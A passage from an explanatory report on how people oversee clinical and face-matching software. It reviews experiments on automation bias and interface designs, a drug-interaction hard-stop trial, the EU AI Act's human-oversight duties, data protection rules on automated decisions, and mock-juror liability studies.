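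Physicians who saw these cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the drop in scores that planted errors caused in the first trial, although the two trials used different models and different physicians. If the cues had no effect on the three cases with sound recommendations, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. The gain on the flawed cases would be larger if the cues also lowered scores on the sound ones by making physicians doubt good advice.

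The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system among the possible remedies for automation bias, and the first cue was meant to provide them. But in an experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, stating the accuracy of a face-matching system made little difference. The 94 participants used the same software throughout, and it was right on about 93% of pairs. For some pairs they were told it was 95% accurate, for others 70%, and for the rest they were given no figure. Their own accuracy did not differ significantly across the three conditions. If the same holds for doctors, most of the improvement in the trial came from the traffic light.

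### When the raters share the error

The light can warn a physician only if the rating models give a wrong recommendation a low rating. This was easier because the researchers planted the errors, so even GPT-5.1 could detect a recommendation that it would not have made. When GPT-5.1 makes the error itself, it is still one of the three raters and is likely to rate its own recommendation highly.

Suppose each rater endorses a wrong recommendation one time in five. If the three err independently, all three endorse 0.8% of the wrong recommendations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one rater always endorses its own mistakes, the share rises to 4%. If whatever misled the first model misleads the other two in the same cases, it could reach 20%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so some overlap in their errors is likely. A physician who has learned to rely on the light may check a wrong recommendation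 less carefully when it has a reassuring colour than when it has no light at all.

Red lights also become less informative when mistakes are rarer. If a light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, and half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, then 90% of red lights are justified. If only 5% of recommendations are wrong, 32% of red lights are justified, and physicians may start to ignore them as they ignore drug alerts. Before using such a signal, a hospital could check for both problems by collecting a model's real mistakes and a sample of its correct answers, then counting how many of each turn the light red.

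### Hiding doubtful predictions

The software can withhold a doubtful prediction instead of marking it, and leave the decision to the clinician. Designers have usually assumed that the clinician will then decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

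Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three, and each disease needs different treatment. The clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, software scored each disease. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers also hid a few correct scores to imitate an imperfect filter. The table covers only decisions on predictions that the filter had marked for hiding.

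| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment withheld when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

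The 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before were much less affected. Their rate of missed treatments was only two percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for the other clinicians. Experience may teach people what the message means, but the experienced group also included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so experience may not explain the difference.

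The filter was also better than a real one could be, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital's software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would show some of the wrong ones.

The result matters for any fallback in which a system hands the cases it cannot decide to a person, as in Gitau's proposal for bone marrow cells. That person knows that the system gave no answer, and knowing this can change their decision.

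### Advice on demand or after a disagreement

Delaying advice lets people form their own view first. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which volunteers in Germany judged pairs of male faces with advice from real software. Half the pairs were mismatches, and the software was right on 92.5% of all pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the software's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it on 27% of those pairs. Having to ask made them less accurate on pairs the software got right, because they often went without a verdict that would have corrected them. They were somewhat more accurate on pairs the software got wrong, but not significantly. When they did ask, they tended to follow the verdict whether it was right or wrong, presumably because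 they had asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

The third experiment had 86 participants. In one part, they saw the software's verdict alongside the faces. In another, they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. The table shows errors per 1,000 pairs, converted from the published percentages. The software alone would have made 75 errors per 1,000 pairs.

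| Type of error | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the software, so saw no verdict | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice makes people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on right advice. The first experiment fits that conclusion, but the third is less simple. The drop from 21 to nine suggests better resistance to wrong advice only because it leaves out the 19 pairs on which the person had already made the software's mistake. Counting those, people ended up agreeing with 28 wrong verdicts instead of 21. They also rejected fewer right verdicts rather than more.

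From the first arrangement to the second, the share of wrong outputs that people rejected (*c* in the override formula) fell from about 72% to 62%, and the share of right outputs that they rejected (*f*) fell from 6.0% to 4.3%. The ratio *c*/*f* therefore rose from about 11.9 to 14.4. With software this accurate, overrides help only if the ratio exceeds 12.3, so people did slightly worse than the software in the first arrangement and slightly better in the second, where their accuracy was 93.2%. The difference in accuracy between the two arrangements was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, the second arrangement would suit a border badly if the extra wrong outputs that people accepted were missed impostors.

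A system that alerts a person only when its result differs from theirs cannot correct a mistake they both make, just as a second reader of mammograms cannot correct a mistake that both readers make.

A referrals desk beside passport gates could borrow part of the design. Officers there know that a gate has refused the traveller, but many refusals have nothing to do with faces. If the screen did not show the reason until the officer had compared the traveller's face with the passport, the officer's judgement would be more independent and managers would have a record of it. However, this would conflict with the current British practice of telling the officer the reason at once.

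### Which goes first, the doctor or the model

Everett and colleagues studied a similar question about diagnosis. Overall scores did not differ significantly between doctors who answered before seeing the language model's opinion and those who saw it first. But doctors who saw the opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect what happens to a patient.

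The model alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary references, so doctors usually benefited when it swayed them. Seeing a less accurate model's opinion first might have done harm. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show which order would make doctors better at rejecting a wrong answer.

When the doctors who answered first changed their minds, their score out of four for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The rises also tended to be larger than the falls. Of the rises, 29 were by two points or more, while 11 of the falls were by one point.

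Everett and colleagues credit these gains to their customised model, which set out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. Their main evidence is the earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which the ordinary version of GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores on the same cases. The comparison is more convincing because doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials, as did the model alone. But 32% of doctors in the earlier trial had never used such a model before, compared with 8% in the later one, so experience may explain some of the difference. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary or the customised model would test whether the customisation caused the gains.

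The customised model also departed from the design, omitting the comparison of the two opinions in 10% of the cases in which the doctor answered first.

### Verdicts and similarity scores

Designers of face-matching software can show users its verdict, the similarity score behind it, or both. In their experiments where the software made no errors and few pairs were mismatched, Mueller and colleagues showed 54 people the score and 56 others only the verdict. A score above 0.5 meant a match. Participants rated each pair from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first alone and then again with the software's output.

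Both kinds of output improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by the same amount. But people who saw verdicts leaned further towards answering "same", even when they answered before seeing the verdict for a pair.

Verdicts probably don't explain all of this lean. The group with verdicts did not lean towards "same" significantly more than another 111 people who judged the same pairs without software. The group with scores leaned less. Scores may therefore counteract an expectation that people form anyway when mismatches are rare. The three groups took part in separate experiments, so differences between participants could also have contributed.

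Changes in people's ratings suggest how scores help. People who saw scores became much more confident when the score was far from the threshold and changed their ratings little when it was close. People who saw verdicts changed their ratings about equally for every pair, which left them too confident on the pairs that were hardest for the software. Mueller and colleagues recommend showing scores to officials for this reason. But the software in their experiments made no mistakes, so they couldn't test whether scores help people catch wrong outputs.

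Other experiments suggest that similarity scores don't help people with wrong verdicts, at least when the verdict is also on the screen. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, 75 people saw the verdict for every pair and a similarity percentage for half of them. The percentages raised accuracy by 1.13 points, but only because people made better use of correct verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, though the difference wasn't significant. Most wrong verdicts had scores close to the cut-off, but people didn't use this clue and instead became more certain of their answers. Carragher and Hancock had also found no significant benefit from adding scores to verdicts.

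One explanation is that people treat a score beside a verdict as support for the verdict, but weigh the evidence when they see only a score. Testing this properly would require a single experiment that randomly assigned people to see verdicts, scores or both, from software that makes real mistakes.

Making people ask for the score did not solve the problem. In the second of three experiments by Kokje and colleagues, 77 people always saw the verdict and could press a key to see the score. They asked for it more often when the verdict was wrong (20% of pairs) than when it was right (12%), so they had some sense of which verdicts to doubt. But right verdicts were much more common, so about 88% of the requests were for pairs the software had got right. After asking, people were less likely to follow the verdict, and they became less accurate on those pairs.

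### Showing the evidence behind the advice

A score of the software's confidence gives a person nothing to check. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of o3, an older OpenAI model. One used tools in a way that physicians could verify, and the other only reasoned. Physicians trusted wrong outputs and distrusted right ones with both versions, but they made significantly fewer of these errors in total with the version that used tools. In 49 of the 50 cases where they found its reasoning circular or invented, they rejected the final output.

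This is encouraging, because the physicians apparently acted on what they found. But the significant result combines the two kinds of error, so it does not show that both became rarer. Better advice could also explain part of the result. If the version with tools was right more often, physicians who mostly trusted both versions would have made fewer errors with it, even if they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

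### A near-hard stop for two drugs

In 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a trial of a more forceful design. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

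The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to one of two groups. In one group, ordering the second drug triggered a near-hard stop, which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other group kept the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened with 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the other group. After six months the university's ethics review board ended the trial because the near-hard stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed, warfarin for two and the antibiotic for two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*,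 though Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed.

The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the near-hard stop would so obviously work that leaving some patients without it would be unethical.

The trial measured success by whether clinicians complied with the block, not by whether they made a good decision. Some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs, but a clinician who gave in to the block when treating one of them still counted as a success. The ten-minute limit may also have missed changes that pharmacists prompted later.

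At the other group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the near-hard stop led them to drop about 85 more. Needed treatment was delayed in four cases, or about one for every 21 of those additional dropped orders. The trial was too small to show how many serious bleeds the other 81 decisions prevented, and so whether the benefit outweighed the delays. It does show that a rule that is right for most patients can still need a quick way around it for the rest. After the trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals had a pharmacist call whenever someone ordered both drugs, because a pharmacist, unlike a block, can ask why the patient needs them.

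Later figures confirm that blocking changes what clinicians do, but do not show that it improves care. At the specialist hospital described in the section on hospital records, mandatory alerts stopped a far larger share of prescriptions than warnings did. However, the two types of alert covered different problems, and doctors were not randomly assigned to either.

### Removing low-value alerts

Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts so that doctors can give more attention to the rest. Masud and colleagues concluded that the hospital in Alabama could probably suppress 52% to 70% of its drug-allergy alerts safely. That would spare doctors 53,000 to 71,000 interruptions a year.

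Cutting alerts would barely change the override rate by itself. Doctors accepted about 1,100 of the 101,492 alerts. Even if the cut removed none of the accepted alerts and doctors behaved as before, they would still override 96% to 98% of the remaining alerts. The larger benefit depends on doctors starting to read alerts they now dismiss by habit.

The Boston kidney alerts give reason to doubt that switching off some alerts makes doctors heed the rest. Those practices had already switched off the warnings about mild kidney problems, yet doctors overrode 78% of the remaining kidney alerts, and reviewers considered most of the sampled overrides unjustified. Perhaps doctors would have overridden even more if the mild warnings had stayed on, or perhaps thousands of poor alerts from the rest of the system had made overriding a habit that removing a few did not break.

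Neither study compared doctors who received fewer alerts with similar doctors who received all of them. A hospital could make this comparison cheaply by switching off the least useful alerts for a random half of its doctors and auditing how both halves respond to alerts about serious dangers.

### The designs compared

The table compares the designs by their effects on correct overrides (of wrong outputs) and mistaken ones (of right outputs).

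| Design change | Effect on correct overrides | Effect on mistaken overrides | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reminder with a traffic light | Probably more | Unknown | One randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors |
| Stated accuracy alone | No clear change | No clear change | Several experiments with volunteers matching faces |
| Hiding doubtful predictions | No wrong output left to reject, but clinicians miss more treatments than without AI | No right output left to reject where the filter hides one | One randomised study with 259 clinicians and an unrealistically good filter |
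| Advice on demand | Perhaps slightly more | More, counting right advice that people never asked to see | One experiment with 80 volunteers |
| Advice only after disagreement | Fewer | Fewer | One experiment with 86 volunteers; few wrong outputs |
| Model's opinion before the doctor's | Not measured | Not measured, though decisions on diagnosis and next steps improved | One randomised trial with 70 doctors; no planted errors |
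| Similarity score instead of a verdict | Unknown, because the software made no errors | Fewer that would admit an impostor, but no better discrimination | Two linked experiments with 110 volunteers |
| Similarity score beside a verdict | No improvement | Slightly fewer at best | Several experiments with volunteers |
| Verifiable use of tools | Unclear | Unclear, though the two kinds of error fell in total | One study with physicians |
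| Near-hard stop | Probably fewer, with four delayed treatments | Probably fewer | One large randomised trial, ended early, that measured obedience |
| Fewer low-value alerts | Fewer needed | Unknown | Audits of records, with no randomised comparison |

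## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Hospitals and border agencies can mostly choose how people check their software. They will have less freedom in the European Union once the main duties of its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, take effect. Data protection law in the EU and Britain already treats a decision differently if a person played a real part in it.

### Article 14, clause by clause

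Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Under the first two paragraphs, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the third, developers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that will use it. Both must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

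The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its human overseers to do:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties concern what a reviewer can do, so a developer who supplies a clear override button has met that part of the article even if nobody uses it. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

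Article 14 describes automation bias only as relying too much on a system. Neither it nor the FDA's test covers people who reject correct outputs, although this was the more common mistake in the face-matching experiments. Stopping a system is also unsafe if the fallback that replaces it is unsafe.

### Two people, with exceptions

Under the two-person rule in the fifth paragraph, an organisation may not act on a match from a *remote biometric identification* system until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines such a system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database.

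The rule does not cover one-to-one verification. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The face comparison in an ordinary passport gate or a courier's selfie check would therefore not count as high-risk under that heading and would not need two reviewers.

The European Commission has published examples of what counts as remote identification. Software that searches a database for offenders after a stadium's ceiling cameras record an incident counts. A camera at the stadium entrance that checks for banned fans does not, because people have to step in front of it to get in. A supermarket system like the one in New Zealand would probably count, since it scans shoppers as they walk past. The shopper would therefore have the protection of a second reviewer and the fan would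 not, even though being wrongly refused entry to a match does much the same harm as being wrongly told to leave a shop.

Border control has its own entry on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* includes live facial recognition that compares camera images at a crossing point with stored records, but excludes the verification of travel documents. A gate that searches a database instead of reading a passport could therefore be high-risk. The two-person rule might still not apply, because the traveller takes an active part by stepping up to the gate.

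The rule exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities from needing a second reviewer if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This could exempt many of the officials whose mistakes do the most harm, since a police mistake can lead to jail rather than removal from a shop. Police who search recorded images for a suspect must still follow Article 26, which forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. That ban might not have helped Robert Dillon in Florida, because the officer had a photo lineup as well as the match.

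Where the rule does apply, its effect depends heavily on what "separately" means. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. It also suggests that automatic log entries can be enough to record the two checks. The article does not prevent the second reviewer from knowing the first reviewer's decision, although knowing it weakens the second check.

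### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards for developers were not ready.

| Type of system | Example | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's high-risk list | Watchlist cameras | 2 December 2027 |
| Products that already need an outside safety assessment | Software that reads mammograms | 2 August 2028 |
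| Systems on the market before those dates | Either of the above | The first significant change of design, or 2 August 2030 at the latest if meant for public authorities |

The rule in the last row leaves a large gap. A company that sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A private clinic could use such software indefinitely.

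Article 14 may not apply to medical software at all. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from directly meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though it could add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The committee voted on 3 December 2026, and the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. The association has an interest in the outcome because its members earn money from compliance assessments.

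Most drug alerts would probably be exempt from the Act, which defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output. The Commission does not count simple rule-based engines as AI, and the alerts in Seoul and Riyadh follow rules that people wrote.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with tighter limits when the decision uses health data or biometric identification. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

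An organisation can avoid these limits by meaningfully involving a person in the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's result does not count.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The bank decides whether to lend, but the court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision by producing the score if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role largely symbolic, noting that Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had and that nobody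 had spoken to the drivers.

The SCHUFA test is hard to apply to accurate systems. If software is right in 99 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 99 and a reviewer who approves everything agrees in all 100, so a court that looked only at agreement rates could hardly distinguish the two.

### The British test

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

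The Act also made many solely automated decisions easier to justify, provided that organisations tell the people affected and allow them to object, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone. Hospitals and organisations that run face checks therefore still have a strong reason to show that a person was meaningfully involved.

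The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, wrote its main guidance on AI before the Act. Under that guidance, reviewers must actively weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors and have the power to override the system. The regulator advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why. It has also suggested testing reviewers with deliberately misleading cases that they should reject. This goes further than Article 14 because it checks what reviewers do.

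### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input.

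He argues that people generally cannot do what the policies require of them, because they follow wrong advice, reject right advice and seldom know whether the advice is right. He also argues that the promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public, so agencies can adopt flawed or controversial systems that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

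The evidence supports the first step for accurate systems, but less so for weak ones. People checking faces did worse than a good system alone, but doctors in Seoul were right to dismiss nearly all of their alerts. The second step also fits some of the cases. Foodstuffs and Sainsbury's blamed human error after shop staff approached the wrong customers. The British Border Force, by contrast, promises not to blame monitoring officers for the system's errors.

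Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans. The public could then review the agency's case before the agency went ahead. Under this rule, Border Force would have needed to test whether one officer can usefully watch ten gates before it raised the limit from five.

If an agency cannot prove that oversight works, this proposal could lead it to go back to people working alone, who may do worse, as people without a good face-matching system did. The agency's evidence should therefore compare the reviewed system with realistic alternatives, including the software alone and staff alone.

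### What else a reviewer provides

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several reasons besides catching errors to involve a person. A person can explain a decision, take responsibility for it, treat the people affected with dignity, or slow down a process that would otherwise move too fast.

A reviewer can also know things the system does not. Some prescribers in Boston may have overridden the system for good reasons that never reached the patient's record. A shopkeeper in Jharkhand may recognise a family whose fingerprints fail. An accuracy test built from stored records would miss this knowledge, or even count a decision based on it as a mistake.

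Green can reply that a hearing is worth little if the reviewer always sides with the machine. Officers in London did not let Shaun Thompson go at once, even after he showed them his documents. Crootof, Kaminski and Price also criticise laws that require a human reviewer without specifying the reviewer's role. Hearing complaints requires time and a way to talk to people, while catching false matches requires a talent for comparing faces. A single officer at a busy desk may not be able to do either job well.

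### How mock jurors judge disagreement

A doctor who has the legal power to override software may also worry about how a court would judge an override. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied this question in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but AI's role varied. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

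| Missed condition | AI missed it too | No AI | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 56.3% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 65.2% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for rejecting a correct AI finding, but agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist compared with having no AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms weakened the effect, at least for the brain bleed.

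In an experiment reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose choice of drug dose harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection.

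These results give radiologists a reason to act on AI findings they do not believe. If the London reading exercise had involved real patients, each woman whose cancer the readers dismissed could have shown a court that the software had flagged her. The far larger number of women whom the readers rightly did not recall would probably never have learned that they had been flagged. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore recall every woman the software flagged.

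Real cases might turn out differently, because jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with one another, and in much of Europe judges decide such cases without a jury. As Gitau notes, the AI Act does not settle how the clinician, the developer and the hospital should share responsibility. A hospital could reduce the pressure by recording why a radiologist rejected a finding and how often the software raises false alarms.

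### Measurement or paperwork

An inspector could use a checklist or an experiment to check compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. A checklist might cover whether staff have learned about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but an organisation could tick every box without its reviewers catching any errors. An experiment measures whether reviewers catch errors, but it needs specialist staff, its results may not apply to another workplace, and it may need repeating after each software update.

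The table applies this distinction to each duty.

| Duty | What paperwork can show | What a test could measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Staff attended a course | Whether reviewers can tell which outputs are wrong | People matching faces mostly could not |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Staff signed a briefing | How many planted errors they accept | Teaching students about it reduced errors of commission but not of omission |
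| Interpret the output | A manual exists | What reviewers think a score or message means | Police in Florida relied heavily on a "93% match" |
| Override the output | There is a button and a policy | How many wrong and right outputs reviewers reject | Overrides help with weak systems and often do harm with accurate ones |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | How fast staff switch to the fallback, and their errors afterwards | Reports of gate failures describe queues, not errors |
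| Have two people confirm a match | The log has two entries | How many false matches the second person catches after the first accepts them | Two checkers in New Zealand did not prevent every mistake |
| Be meaningfully involved | The job description gives the power to change decisions | Whether reviewers change wrong decisions | Some British border officers felt pressure to admit people |

Awareness of automation bias and authority to override are the hardest to test directly. A reviewer who can describe automation bias perfectly may still fall for it, so it is more useful to measure how reviewers respond to wrong outputs. A reviewer may also have formal authority to override the system but meet objections from a manager when using it. Anonymous staff surveys can reveal that pressure, as they may at the border, but they rely on self-reports and can't show what staff would have decided without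 it.

Testing whether staff override errors is fairly practical. Airport baggage screening already uses a similar method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Suppose a desk handles 1,000 cases a day and one case in every 200 contains a planted error, which gives 100 planted errors in 20 days. If staff caught half of them, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 40% and 60%. But an agent who handles 36 cases a day would need more than two years to see 100 planted errors, so the test would work for the team but hardly for any one member. Hospitals cannot safely plant errors in the care of real patients, but they can test staff on old cases with known outcomes.

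A regulator would still have to decide what counts as a pass. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify after the fact whatever it had done. The override formula could supply a standard, but only after someone chooses *R*, the harm of rejecting a right output relative to accepting a wrong one. Experiments cannot settle that choice. At a border, it means deciding how many honest travellers it is acceptable to delay to stop one impostor.
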